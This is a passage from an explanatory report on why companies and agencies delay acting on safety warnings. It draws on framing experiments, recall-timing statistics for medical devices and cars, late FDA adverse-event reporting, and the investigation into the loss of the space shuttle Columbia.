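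People may behave worse in a role than they expect to. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong (1977) had groups act as the board of the drug company Upjohn and decide what to do about Panalba, a profitable drug that could kill patients. Competitors' drugs gave the same benefits with almost no side effects. Armstrong based the exercise on a real case but invented the losses from each option. An immediate recall would cost stockholders $20 million and customers nothing, while fighting a government ban would cost stockholders $4 million and customers $33.8 million.

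None of the 57 groups in the basic version withdrew the drug, and 79% tried to block the ban. When Armstrong described the case in a questionnaire, 97% of 71 respondents called that decision irresponsible and only 2% said they would have made it. The comparison is imperfect because the respondents answered alone and already knew what Upjohn had done, but it suggests that private answers to a scenario poorly predict what a board will do. Most participants were students, but 73% of the groups from advanced management courses also tried to block the ban.

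Armstrong also tried to change the groups' decisions. Showing them the losses to customers and employees did not help by itself, and neither did telling them that the board represented everyone with a stake in the company. The share that tried to block the ban fell to 22% of 116 groups when they saw these losses and were either told this about the board or had customers and employees represented on it. Only 21% of these groups recalled the drug immediately.

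The Panalba boards faced an obvious danger, understood the harm and let it continue, as the deterrence account would predict. Participants in the recall experiment had no sales to protect and no lawsuit to fear, yet they were less willing to recall a device when they did not understand the defect. Delay can therefore also arise without bad faith, and Tinsley (2023) similarly attributes the failure to learn from near misses partly to bad leadership and partly to basic psychology.

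However, an executive who wants to protect sales can also ask for the root cause, and the minutes of the meeting would look the same. The company's next steps are more informative, because a manager who wants the answer will pay for the investigation, set a deadline and perhaps pause sales until it is finished.

Field data give the experiments some support. In *Product Recall Decisions in Medical Device Supply Chains* (2018), Mukherjee and Sinha link noisy user reports with underreaction, and such reports also leave managers unsure what has gone wrong. But real reports differ in many ways at once, so these data cannot isolate the effect of an unknown cause as the experiment did.

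## How leaders' framing of a risk changes the response

Framing a risk means describing it as a particular kind of problem, such as a safety, legal, cost or reputation problem. In the near-miss experiments by Tinsley and colleagues, people who saw an event as a disaster that almost happened took less risk than people who saw it as a disaster that did not occur. Leaders choose between similar framings whenever they describe a warning.

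*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) defines a decision frame as a person's conception of the possible acts, their outcomes and the contingencies that connect them. The frame depends partly on the wording of the problem and partly on the decision-maker's own norms and habits. In a company, the frame usually determines which department takes charge, what that department accepts as evidence, who has to prove what, and which responses anyone considers.

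NASA's managers could treat the foam that struck Columbia as a danger to the crew or as a maintenance job that could wait until the shuttle was back on the ground. At a workshop described by Harvard Medical School, Amy Edmondson suggested that everyday words may have encouraged the milder view, since "foam" is not frightening and a "shuttle" sounds like a dull, predictable way to travel.

### One set of complaints, four frames

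Suppose a company that makes electric blankets receives five complaints in a month about controllers that got hot enough to scorch the bedding. No one has been injured yet. The table gives a plausible response under each of four frames.

| Frame | Who takes charge | What counts as evidence | Who must prove what | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Product safety team | The complaints themselves, and how bad a fire could be | Anyone who wants to keep selling must show that the blanket is safe | Pause shipments and warn owners |
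| Legal exposure | Lawyers | Signs of misuse, and whether a claim would succeed in court | An injured customer must show that the blanket caused the injury | Preserve documents and settle with the five customers |
| Public relations | Communications staff | Press enquiries and social media posts | Anyone who wants a public warning must show that silence would be worse | Draft a statement and watch for coverage |
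| Technical quality | Engineers | A fault that they can reproduce in the laboratory | Anyone who alleges a defect must demonstrate it | Test returned controllers and improve the next production run |

Treating the risk as a technical problem may produce the best blanket in the long run. But a better controller in next month's blankets doesn't protect people who already own a blanket with the old controller, and engineers working on the next production run may never discuss a recall.

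The safety and legal frames can lead to opposite decisions even if everyone agrees on the chance of a defect. In the earlier worked example, a safety manager who counts all the harm would recall the product after five complaints, while a lawyer who counts only the company's liability would wait.

A lawyer may be the first to insist that the company report the hazard to the regulator, so lawyers are not always the slower group. Communications staff may also want a quick recall if journalists have started calling, but may see no need for one otherwise, even though the blankets are just as dangerous.

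Companies that run chatbots, like manufacturers, choose how to frame a risk. They can treat an alarming conversation as a safety problem or as a question of the user's privacy.

### Threats and opportunities

According to *Strategic Issues*, a systematic review, management researchers have most often used a simpler scheme, proposed by Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson in 1987, that sorts issues into threats and opportunities. An issue looks like a threat if it is negative, is likely to bring a loss and leaves leaders with little control, and like an opportunity if it is positive, is likely to bring a gain and leaves them with a fair amount of control.

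In Dutton and Jackson's theory, whether leaders label an issue a threat or an opportunity affects what they notice afterwards and what they do. Dutton and Jackson expected leaders who saw a threat to make changes inside the organisation, where they have more control, and leaders who saw an opportunity to act on the world outside. An early warning about a product has all the features of a threat. If the theory is right, a company will tighten factory inspections more readily than it will contact customers.

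A leader could instead describe the warning as a chance to fix the product while the problem is small, but the benefit of doing so is doubtful. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* tested whether the labels "threat" and "opportunity" led to different actions. It found that threats had the effects earlier research had predicted, but opportunities did not.

That study also distinguished loss of control from likely loss, both of which the word "threat" can cover. Threat-rigidity theory predicts that people who feel they are losing control will fall back on familiar, cautious responses. Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory predicts that people who face a likely loss will often gamble to avoid it. A warning about a product can involve both, so leaders who see it as a threat may become either more or less cautious.

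In *The creation of momentum for change*, Dutton and Duncan (1987) instead propose that once something draws attention to an issue, decision-makers judge how urgent it is and whether acting on it is feasible, and that these judgments affect how much momentum for change builds. In *Toward an integrative cartography of two strategic issue diagnosis frameworks*, Julian and Ofori‐Dankwa (2008) treat the threat and opportunity approach as mainly about automatic, emotional reactions, and the urgency and feasibility approach as mainly about deliberate thought.

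Feasibility may help explain why managers in the recall experiment were less willing to recall a device when they did not know the root cause. They may have considered the problem urgent but seen no way to fix it. If so, leaders could speed up the response by asking for a step that is feasible without knowing the cause, such as a pause in sales.

### Losses and gains

In their best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman changed only the wording of a choice. They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the students, 72% chose the certain option.

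Another 155 students chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal in several groups, including university faculty and physicians.

Most people also gambled when the losses were financial. Of 150 respondents, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $750, although the expected loss is the same. A modified version of the problem with real payoffs gave similar results.

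Prospect theory explains this by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. Losing $1,000 would therefore feel less than a third worse than losing $750.

Suppose a recall would cost a company $20 million for certain, while waiting carries a one-in-five chance of losing $100 million. The expected cost is $20 million either way. If executives see both options as losses, they are somewhat inclined to gamble and wait.

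The strength of this inclination depends on the odds. In 1992 the two psychologists fitted their theory to the choices of 25 graduate students. For the typical student, how bad a loss felt was proportional to its size raised to the power of 0.88. On that scale, a $20 million loss scores 14.0 and a $100 million loss scores 57.5. A one-in-five chance of the larger loss scores 11.5, less than the 14.0 for a certain $20 million recall, so waiting feels better. If nothing else mattered, executives would wait until the chance of the $100 million loss reached 24%.

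But people also give small probabilities too much weight. In the 1992 estimates, a 20% chance of a loss counts as about 26%, which raises the score for waiting to 14.8 and makes the recall feel slightly better. The inclination to gamble returns at higher probabilities, which people underweight. Suppose the company would pay for only $40 million of the harm. Waiting and recalling would then have equal expected costs at a probability of 50%, but by these estimates the executives would not recall until the probability reached 64%.

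The reference point also affects the choice. If the finance department has already written off the whole potential loss, a recall looks like a sure way to save part of the money, while waiting offers a chance to save all of it. People usually prefer the certain option when choosing between gains. The table applies the same estimates to both descriptions and gives the chance of harm above which a recall feels better than waiting.

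| What the company would lose if the harm occurred | Equal expected cost | Seen as losses | Seen as savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 18% | 4% |
| $40 million | 50% | 64% | 29% |

These figures are rough, because students choosing between small gambles may not behave like executives spending shareholders' money. Still, they suggest that loss framing causes the most delay at companies that already have a financial reason to wait because they expect to pay for only part of the harm.

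Reference points can also shift without anybody intending it. A gambler who has lost $140 at the racetrack may see a $10 bet on a long shot as a chance to break even. An executive whose division is behind its budget might similarly see waiting to act on a warning as a chance to catch up.

A recall is unappealing partly because its cost is certain. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, most people thought a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100. When both probabilities were a tenth as large, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. Executives may therefore object to paying for a recall mainly because waiting offers some chance of paying nothing.

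Looking at several decisions together could make waiting less attractive. If a company waited on ten such products with independent risks, it would have an 89% chance of at least one $100 million loss. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people usually consider such decisions one at a time.

Wording can also make a partial remedy sound complete. In an unpublished study, people found a vaccine less attractive when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely strains. Under both descriptions, the vaccine cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Similarly, a company that recalls one bad batch of blankets can say that it has "eliminated the faulty batch" or that it has halved the number of dangerous blankets in people's homes. The first description makes it easier to forget the dangerous blankets that remain.

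### Contests over the frame

In these experiments the researcher picks the wording, whereas people in a company argue over it. Sarah Kaplan's *Framing Contests* (2008) is a field study of how managers at a communications technology company made strategy during a period of great uncertainty. They disagreed about where the market was going and what kinds of solution made sense, so they tried to win support for their own frame, for instance by building up its legitimacy, questioning a rival's, or adjusting it to appeal to colleagues. The managers who did this most skilfully shaped the frame that prevailed.

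*When Shared Frames Become Contested* (2016) applies the idea to a large medical device maker, drawing on 16 months of fieldwork. It examines how managers from different functional areas tried to change the company's capabilities as its environment shifted, and how their efforts could set off framing contests.

Both studies are about business strategy, not warnings of harm, so they are only indirect evidence about recalls. They suggest that a safety engineer with good data can lose an argument to a colleague who is better at describing the problem in terms executives care about. A long dispute also favours those who want to wait, since the company usually keeps selling the product until the dispute ends.

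### When NASA's leaders stressed safety

In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Robin Dillon, Peter Madsen and colleagues studied how leaders' priorities affect whether people recognize near misses. They used NASA's database of anomalies on unmanned missions, which covered flights from 1989 to 2010, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). They wanted to know when people at NASA reported a near miss as a near miss instead of passing it off as a success.

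Reporting rates were higher when NASA had a stronger safety climate, meaning its leaders emphasised safety more relative to other goals such as efficiency. Rates were also higher when more was at stake in a project. Each factor had its own effect, and the two also interacted.

This NASA research is some of the best field evidence on framing, because the missions were real and the researchers did not choose cases because they had ended in disaster. It has two main weaknesses. The database contains only reported near misses, so a rise in reports could mean that staff recognised more near misses or that more occurred. NASA could also have changed its reporting rules, budgets or staffing when its leaders changed their emphasis.

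The researchers therefore ran follow-up laboratory experiments and confirmed that both factors made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports similar results from three studies with MBA students and with NASA managers and contractors. Subtle cues about accountability, the project's significance and risk aversion led people to examine near misses more critically. These results warrant some caution because psychologists have often failed to replicate the effects of subtle cues.

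In a doctoral dissertation, Wilson Mumpower (2016) had 197 members of the US Army read one of four messages from a leader before they planned for a scenario. The messages differed in how optimistic they were and how strongly they encouraged alertness to problems, but which message people read made no significant difference. In a second experiment, with 481 working adults, people who read an optimistic message produced worse contingency plans than people who read one that encouraged alertness. The message did not affect willingness to voice dissent in either experiment.

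The Army participants planned better than the other adults whichever message they read. Wilson Mumpower attributes this to the Army's culture, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. If that explanation is right, a leader's wording matters most in organisations without strong safety habits, which probably include many manufacturers.

Madsen told BYU News that leaders have to back up what they say about safety, because employees are very good at working out what managers really value. This makes the NASA result harder to interpret, because leaders who talk more about safety may also spend more on it, and the spending could be what raises reporting.

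### Cause or excuse

Experiments can show that framing changes a choice. In a real company, however, an executive who has already decided to keep selling a product can pick the framing that best justifies the decision. In that case, a better framing would not have changed the executive's mind.

NASA's handling of Boeing's Starliner capsule may be an example. In June 2024, Starliner temporarily lost full control of its movement as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts on board. It regained control and docked, but NASA later decided it was not safe enough to bring them home. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), NASA did not classify the flight as its most serious type of mishap until February 2026. One criterion for that classification is a direct cost of at least $2 million, and NASA's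 administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the flight had exceeded this about a hundredfold.

ArcaMax reports that the label would have triggered an independent review, which NASA did not begin until February 2025. In ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026), Isaacman blames internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on track. He took over in December 2025 and was describing other people's motives. Boeing thanked NASA for the investigation and said it had made substantial progress on technical fixes and significant cultural changes.

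If Isaacman is right, the milder label was an excuse for the managers who preferred it. It may still have caused a delay, because the more serious label would have triggered an independent review sooner. An excuse can also mislead people who had no part in the decision, such as engineers who see "quality issue" on a form and treat the problem as less serious. Kaplan similarly concluded that frames help produce decisions as well as justify them afterward.

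Dated documents can help show whether the way a risk was described led to a decision or was used to justify it afterward. If executives agreed to keep selling the blankets before anyone described the scorching as a quality problem, that description cannot have caused their decision. The reverse order is weaker evidence that the description did cause it, since an executive may have decided earlier without writing it down.

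Consistency is another test. Someone who insists on a proven root cause before a recall should want equally strong proof before telling customers that the product is safe. A frame that changes whenever the evidence goes against the company is also suspicious. For instance, executives might call the scorching a technical question until engineers reproduce the fault, then call it a legal one. Such a pattern does not prove dishonesty, because people can sincerely come to see a problem in the way that suits them.

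The most convincing evidence would come from a company that changed who received complaints for reasons unrelated to any particular product, such as a merger or a new computer system. Researchers could compare how quickly the company acted on similar complaints before and after the change. If it acted faster when complaints went to a safety team than when they went to lawyers, the framing of the risk would be a likely cause, provided the safety team did not also have more money or more authority to stop sales.

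## Statistical studies of when companies recall and report

A company that starts a recall of a drug or medical device must give the FDA a defect awareness date, the day it first became aware of the defect. Researchers count response delay from that day to compare how quickly companies respond to warnings. In *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021), Alex Mills, who studies recalls at Baruch College in New York, puts the average delay at FDA-regulated firms at about 90 days.

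*Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel) reports that the US car regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not ask for such a date. It does require carmakers to submit a chronology of the main events that led to each recall. *The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, 2022) took the earliest date from the chronologies of 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers between 2009 and 2018. In one of these recalls, a supplier told General Motors on 28 April 2015 about a problem with a machine that assembled steering parts. GM opened an investigation on 1 May and decided on a recall on 26 June, 59 days after the warning.

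Average delays ranged from 124 days at Jaguar to 733 at Suzuki. Delays also varied widely within companies. GM's ranged from 5 days to 2,581, or about seven years.

These figures depend on the date from which the delay is counted. An earlier study counted from the day NHTSA opened a formal investigation, and found that Toyota had the shortest average delay of any carmaker, at 214 days. Counting from when Toyota became aware of the problem gives an average of 429 days, one of the longer ones. The two studies covered different recalls, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference.

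The main weakness of awareness dates is that companies supply them. A company that wants to look prompt can count from the meeting where its engineers confirmed the defect instead of from the first complaint. To check the dates, Astvansh and colleagues compared them with 1.6 million complaints to NHTSA. Someone had complained about the same defect before the company's stated awareness date in only 21 recalls, or 1%. Counting every doubtful match would raise this to 5%. The result is reassuring, but the comparison would miss cases where a company's engineers had seen the fault in their own tests or its dealers were already replacing the part under warranty.

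### Chief executives who own shares

To find out which companies are slow, researchers often use survival analysis, a set of methods for studying the time until an event. One of these methods is the accelerated failure time model. If T is the number of days until a recall and x is some feature of the company, the model is:

log T = a + bx + other features + random error

Each one-unit increase in x multiplies the delay by e^b, so a positive b means a longer delay. Multiplying the delay suits recall data better than adding a fixed number of days, because delays range from days to years and cannot be negative.

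*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (Darby, Ketchen and colleagues, 2023) applied this model to 2,144 medical device recalls at 50 public companies from 2002 to 2015. Companies recalled devices more slowly when their chief executives owned more of the stock, and the difference was larger for severe defects. Ujjal Mukherjee, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois that a 2% increase in the percentage of shares owned by the chief executive was associated with a 26-day delay. *Device recall delays linked to CEO stock shares, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, interprets this as two percentage points. This reading is more plausible, because a rise from 1% to 1.02% of the company's shares could hardly account for a 26-day delay.

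If a typical recall takes 90 days, another 26 days is an increase of 29%, which makes b about 0.13 for each percentage point. If a chief executive owned four more percentage points instead of two, the model would predict a total delay of about 150 days.

The researchers also ran an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price predicted from the rest of the market. Waiting an extra three weeks to start a recall nearly doubled the stock market penalty on average. The effect was strongest for severe defects and not statistically significant for minor ones.

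This is puzzling, because chief executives with a lot of stock have the most to lose from a larger penalty. Perhaps they do not know about it. Mukherjee hopes executives will learn from the study that "the waiting game doesn't ultimately work". But the study includes only companies that eventually recalled the device. Suppose a prompt recall costs a company 1% of its market value and a late one costs 2%. If more than half of the companies that wait never have to recall anything, waiting is cheaper on average, even though every late recall in the data looks like a mistake. An executive who understood this might wait for the reason given in the deterrence account.

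The link between shareholding and delay could also have another cause. For example, chief executives with large stakes may be founders, and founders' companies may make newer devices whose faults are harder to diagnose. The result held when Darby and colleagues matched similar companies, tested whether the causation might run the other way, and used other statistical models. But matching can only account for features that the researchers recorded, and 50 companies is a small sample for a study of chief executives, regardless of how many recalls they made.

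### New chief executives and other leaders

For consumer products such as toys and furniture, researchers have no date for when a company became aware of a problem, so they can count recalls but cannot measure how long companies took to make them. Kevin Mayo, George Ball and Mills counted recalls at 125 public companies, which appointed 307 new chief executives and made 584 voluntary recalls between 1992 and 2016. *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* reports that recalls were 77% more likely in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later.

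The researchers' explanation is that new chief executives can blame their predecessors for the defect, while longer-serving ones would have to take the blame themselves. The pattern was stronger when the previous chief executive had left under poor circumstances, which supports this explanation. But companies often change their leaders because something has gone wrong, and a company in trouble may have more defective products to recall. A new chief executive may also order a review that turns up old problems, or improve quality over the following years so that fewer recalls are necessary. The blame explanation fits the escalation experiments, in which people favoured their own earlier choices, but we can't tell from the number of recalls which of these explanations is correct.

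The makeup of a company's board may also affect its recall decisions. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* examined 4,271 medical recalls at 92 companies from 2002 to 2013. Companies with women on their boards announced recalls for severe defects 28 days, or 35%, sooner than those with all-male boards, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. These companies also made more recalls for minor defects, which are easier to hide.

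*The Politics of Product Safety* compared recalls at 88 medical companies with the politics of their top executives, whom it placed on a scale from liberal to conservative based on their political donations. Companies whose executives were one standard deviation more liberal than average made 1.1 fewer serious recalls a year but took 22 days longer to start them. They also had fewer reports of harm from poor product quality. A company can therefore be slow to recall and still sell safer products than its rivals, so delay is a poor measure of how much a company cares about safety.

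The studies of shareholding, female directors and politics all use recalls by public medical companies from roughly the same years, so they are not independent. If researchers tested 20 features of leaders that made no difference to recalls, they should expect one to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. It would be good to see the same pattern in later recalls or in another country before relying on any of these results. *Product Recall*, a review of marketing research on the subject by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, found no study that used the rich data from regulators in Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

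### Confusing complaints and bad press

Recall timing also varies with the quality of the warning. *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry* (Jia, 2024) compared the text of drivers' complaints with the defects described in 991 US car recalls from 1993 to 2019. Carmakers decided on recalls faster when the complaints were highly relevant to the defect and more slowly when they were varied and ambiguous. The delay associated with ambiguity was longer when the complaints described a severe defect or came from diverse sources.

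These results are consistent with the recall experiment, in which managers were less willing to recall a device when they did not understand its fault. But Jia could judge a complaint's relevance only because the carmaker had since identified the defect. A manager who reads a complaint about a stalling engine does not yet know whether the ignition switch, the fuel pump or the driver is at fault. Some complaints that now look highly relevant may have been hard to pick out at the time.

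In their work on medical devices, Mukherjee and Sinha linked large companies with diverse products to underreaction, and found that specialised companies with clear divisions reacted faster. Mukherjee told the University of Illinois News Bureau that a company with many versions of its products can become inattentive to signs of failure, and recommended making each division responsible for particular products. This is close to Ocasio's argument that a company's structure determines which problems its managers notice.

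Managers may also pay more attention to safety problems when journalists report on them. In *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm’s Voluntary Product Recalls*, Astvansh, Wang and Shi followed 22 carmakers month by month from June 2009 to December 2020. More news about the safety of a carmaker's products led to more voluntary recalls, meaning those the company started before NHTSA opened an investigation. Negative coverage strengthened the effect, while positive coverage made no difference. The effect was weaker for carmakers whose products had good ratings in the media, perhaps because their managers felt their reputation could withstand bad news.

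A dangerous defect could cause both the news stories and the recall, so the researchers used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on changes in news coverage that come from a source unrelated to the defects. How well this works depends on whether the source really is unrelated. They also found that news coverage had no effect on recalls that followed a NHTSA investigation, where managers have less choice, or on voluntary recalls for minor defects. The results suggest that some companies already have enough information to recall a product, but do so only when silence becomes more damaging to them.

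### Waiting for a rival to go first

A company can reduce the attention it gets by announcing a recall just after another company's. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Ball and three colleagues studied 3,117 US car recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73% of them came in clusters. On average, a cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first. The stock market penalty for the first recall in a cluster was up to 67% larger than for those that followed.

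They identified the clusters with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. In a common version, the rate of recalls at time t is:

rate(t) = μ + Σ αe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate of recalls, and the sum covers all earlier recalls, with tᵢ the time of each. Each recall raises the rate by α at first, and β sets how quickly the increase fades. If recalls did not influence one another, α would be zero.

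The 73% figure is less striking than it sounds. The Kelley School of Business reports 266 clusters. At 34 days each, they would cover about 9,000 days, or 52% of the 48 years, so about half of the recalls would have fallen on those days even if recalls had been spread evenly over the whole period. Random events also bunch together to some extent, so a method that looks for clusters will find some even when the timing is random.

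The difference in stock market penalties is better evidence that companies have a reason to wait. So is the finding that 31% of Toyota's recalls set off a cluster, compared with 5% to 9% for other companies. Ball argues that carmakers prefer to hide behind a rival with an excellent reputation for quality. But a recall by Toyota may also lead engineers elsewhere to check the same part in their own cars, which is what safety officials would want. Carmakers also share suppliers, and 47% of the recalls in *The Recall Decision Exposed* involved a supplier. On 21 August 2017, for example, Ford announced a recall over leaking fuel tank valves, and within days Honda recalled cars over a fuel tank problem and Chrysler over an oil hose. Honda and Chrysler might have been waiting for another carmaker to announce a recall first, or their engineers might have finished their work that week.

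The dates when carmakers learned of their faults would help to settle this. If Honda had known about its fault for months, the timing would look suspicious, but a carmaker that learned of a fault after Ford's announcement could not have been waiting for that announcement. The researchers recommended that NHTSA collect and publish these dates for every recall.

Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025), in *Recall Campaign Timing*, also found that carmakers gained by delaying their recalls relative to their competitors', although the gains diminished. This is consistent with the larger penalty for late device recalls, because a company may lose by delaying the recall of a severe defect for months and still gain by waiting two weeks for a rival to recall first. Investors' reactions to recalls ranged from a 17% loss to a 6% gain in the studies reviewed by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, so no single figure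 for the penalty means much.

### Late reports to the regulator

Device makers must also tell the FDA about individual malfunctions, injuries and deaths, normally within 30 days of learning of them. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, of how often they report on time. The study covered 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022.

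Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports on time. They filed 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| All | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

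Among manufacturers' reports with a usable date, 16% were late. The share was 22.4% for the highest-risk devices and 6.9% for the lowest-risk ones. BMJ Group announced that manufacturers missed the deadline for over 1.2 million reports, but that total includes 685,094 without a usable date, some of which may have been on time.

Three companies filed more than half of the late adverse event reports for medical devices. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) attributes 25.2% of the late reports to Becton Dickinson (BD), 19.5% to Medtronic and 10.1% to Dentsply. An industry-wide average is therefore a poor guide to a typical manufacturer.

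Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports. Its manufacturer had steadily filed other reports on time, then filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Alexander Everhart, the study's lead author, told the Association of Health Care Journalists that manufacturers might be sitting on information, "maybe not in a nefarious way".

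A BD spokesperson told MedTech Dive that after an inspection in March 2020, the company reviewed 2 million service records dating from 2018 and found the events it reported. BD said that the reports were not delayed customer complaints and that it had since improved its computer and quality management systems.

The researchers acknowledge that some manufacturers may have needed time to verify events and gather more information. That could explain a report that was a few weeks late, but about two-thirds of the late reports came after more than six months. Checking cases one at a time should also spread late reports out over time instead of producing them in batches. A batch is more likely if a company withheld the reports or, as BD says happened with its own, overlooked them until somebody went back through the files. In both cases the FDA lacked warnings that the manufacturer had, but only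 a company that withheld reports would have done so knowingly.

### Careful investigation or reluctance

Slow recalls may be similarly innocent, because engineers need time to confirm a defect, find its cause and work out which products have it. A company that skips these steps may recall the wrong products. The car data give this explanation some support, since companies took longer and listed more steps in their chronologies when a recall covered more vehicles. But larger recalls also cost more, so a company reluctant to recall would delay them too.

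In *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the number of steps a company took and how long it took. If thoroughness were the main cause of delay, companies that took more steps should generally have been slower. Fiat Chrysler averaged more than seven steps, among the most of any carmaker, but was still comparatively quick. Recalls that involved a supplier took more steps than others but not necessarily more time. The number of steps is a crude measure of care, though, because one step could be a phone call and another six months of tests.

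*Before It's Too Late* tests the explanation more directly, using a mathematical model of a profit-maximising manufacturer that chooses how hard to investigate a defect and when to recall. Sales follow a Bass diffusion model, growing as early buyers influence others and then falling as the market fills up. In the model, the manufacturer considers delay if it notices the defect early, when most sales are still to come. It also considers delay if publicity about a recall would hurt sales badly, or if profit margins are high relative to the cost of a recall.

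A manufacturer that considers delay investigates less, and it cuts its effort further when the defect is more likely to lead to a recall. The researchers found supporting evidence in data on car recalls. If companies delayed in order to investigate carefully, we would expect the opposite. But outsiders can rarely see how hard a company is investigating, so the result gives more reason to doubt the excuse of careful investigation in general than to reject it in a particular case.

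Careful investigation also does not readily explain why companies delay longer when the chief executive owns more stock, or why voluntary recalls increase after bad press. Engineers' tests take the same time regardless of who owns the shares. Reluctance therefore probably causes some of the delay, although nobody has shown how much. Mayo said the tenure researchers could not tell whether chief executives were aware of what they were doing, and Mukherjee likewise said those with more stock might be delaying recalls "intentionally or unintentionally".

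### Defects that nobody recalled

Recall records leave out every warning that did not end in a recall, which can make careful companies look worse than they are. Suppose two companies each receive ten warnings, of which three are real. One recalls all ten products after 10 days. The other investigates each warning for 90 days and recalls only the three defective products. In the data, the second company takes nine times as long to recall a product, and the seven needless recalls it avoided do not appear. However, its investigations also leave users of the three defective products exposed to the danger for an extra 80 days.

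The omission can also make a bad company look better than it is. A third company might recall one obviously dangerous product after 10 days and leave its other two defective products on sale, and its average delay would still be the same as the first company's. Survival analysis can normally handle cases in which the event has not happened yet by counting the time passed so far, but only if somebody has recorded those cases.

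Studies that count recalls have the same problem. Jia found that carmakers made fewer recalls when the chief executive also chaired the board, but the count doesn't show whether those companies built better cars or were better at avoiding recalls.

Damavandi and Astvansh point out that earlier research on regulators had looked almost exclusively at investigations that led to a recall. Adding investigations that closed without a recall would help, but these cover only defects that had already come to the regulator's attention. For researchers to study the rest, regulators would have to require companies to record when each internal investigation began, what prompted it and why it closed, even if the company decided there was nothing to recall.

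## Official investigations of Columbia, General Motors and Boeing

Recall statistics can show how long companies take to act, but not what people inside them said in the meantime. Official investigators can often find this out by reading emails and questioning the people who wrote them. Three of the fullest inquiries concern the space shuttle Columbia, an ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars and Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Columbia was part of a government programme with no sales to protect, but much of the theory about late responses is based on its case.

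### Columbia: sixteen days in orbit

The space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam came off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to NASA (2013), the foam was 21 to 27 inches long and was moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. It breached the heat shield on the front edge of the wing (Spaceflight Now), and the shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

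NASA had known about falling foam for two decades. Its design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris, yet after Columbia's first flight in 1981 technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures. With each safe landing, engineers and managers became more inclined to see falling foam as a maintenance problem, a clear case of normalization of deviance.

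In October 2002, foam from that part of the tank hit a booster rocket during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers had given that label to every earlier foam loss they knew of from the same place. This time they ordered a study instead, due after the next launch, and later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's planned return. They were trying to launch a part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004 and had no spare days left.

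NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area of the fuel tank on the next shuttle flight. Based on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's figures, the chance was about 90%. The safety office had left out three known foam losses and had assumed that no foam fell on flights without pictures.

The day after Columbia's launch, the photo analysts saw the strike on film. No camera had a clear view of the damage, so their chair asked a shuttle manager to get military images of the wing in orbit. By that afternoon, before any analysis had started, other managers had said the strike was not a safety problem.

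Engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, worked through the weekend with a model called Crater, which predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. They discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests. But those tests had used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam that struck Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches.

On 21 January, the engineers assessing the damage agreed that they needed images. Their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed his own managers in NASA's engineering directorate, and a contractor's manager phoned Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager. Austin called the Defense Department that day to ask how to get the images. The next morning, the manager the photo analysts had approached also called, and the military began to look for a suitable telescope or satellite.

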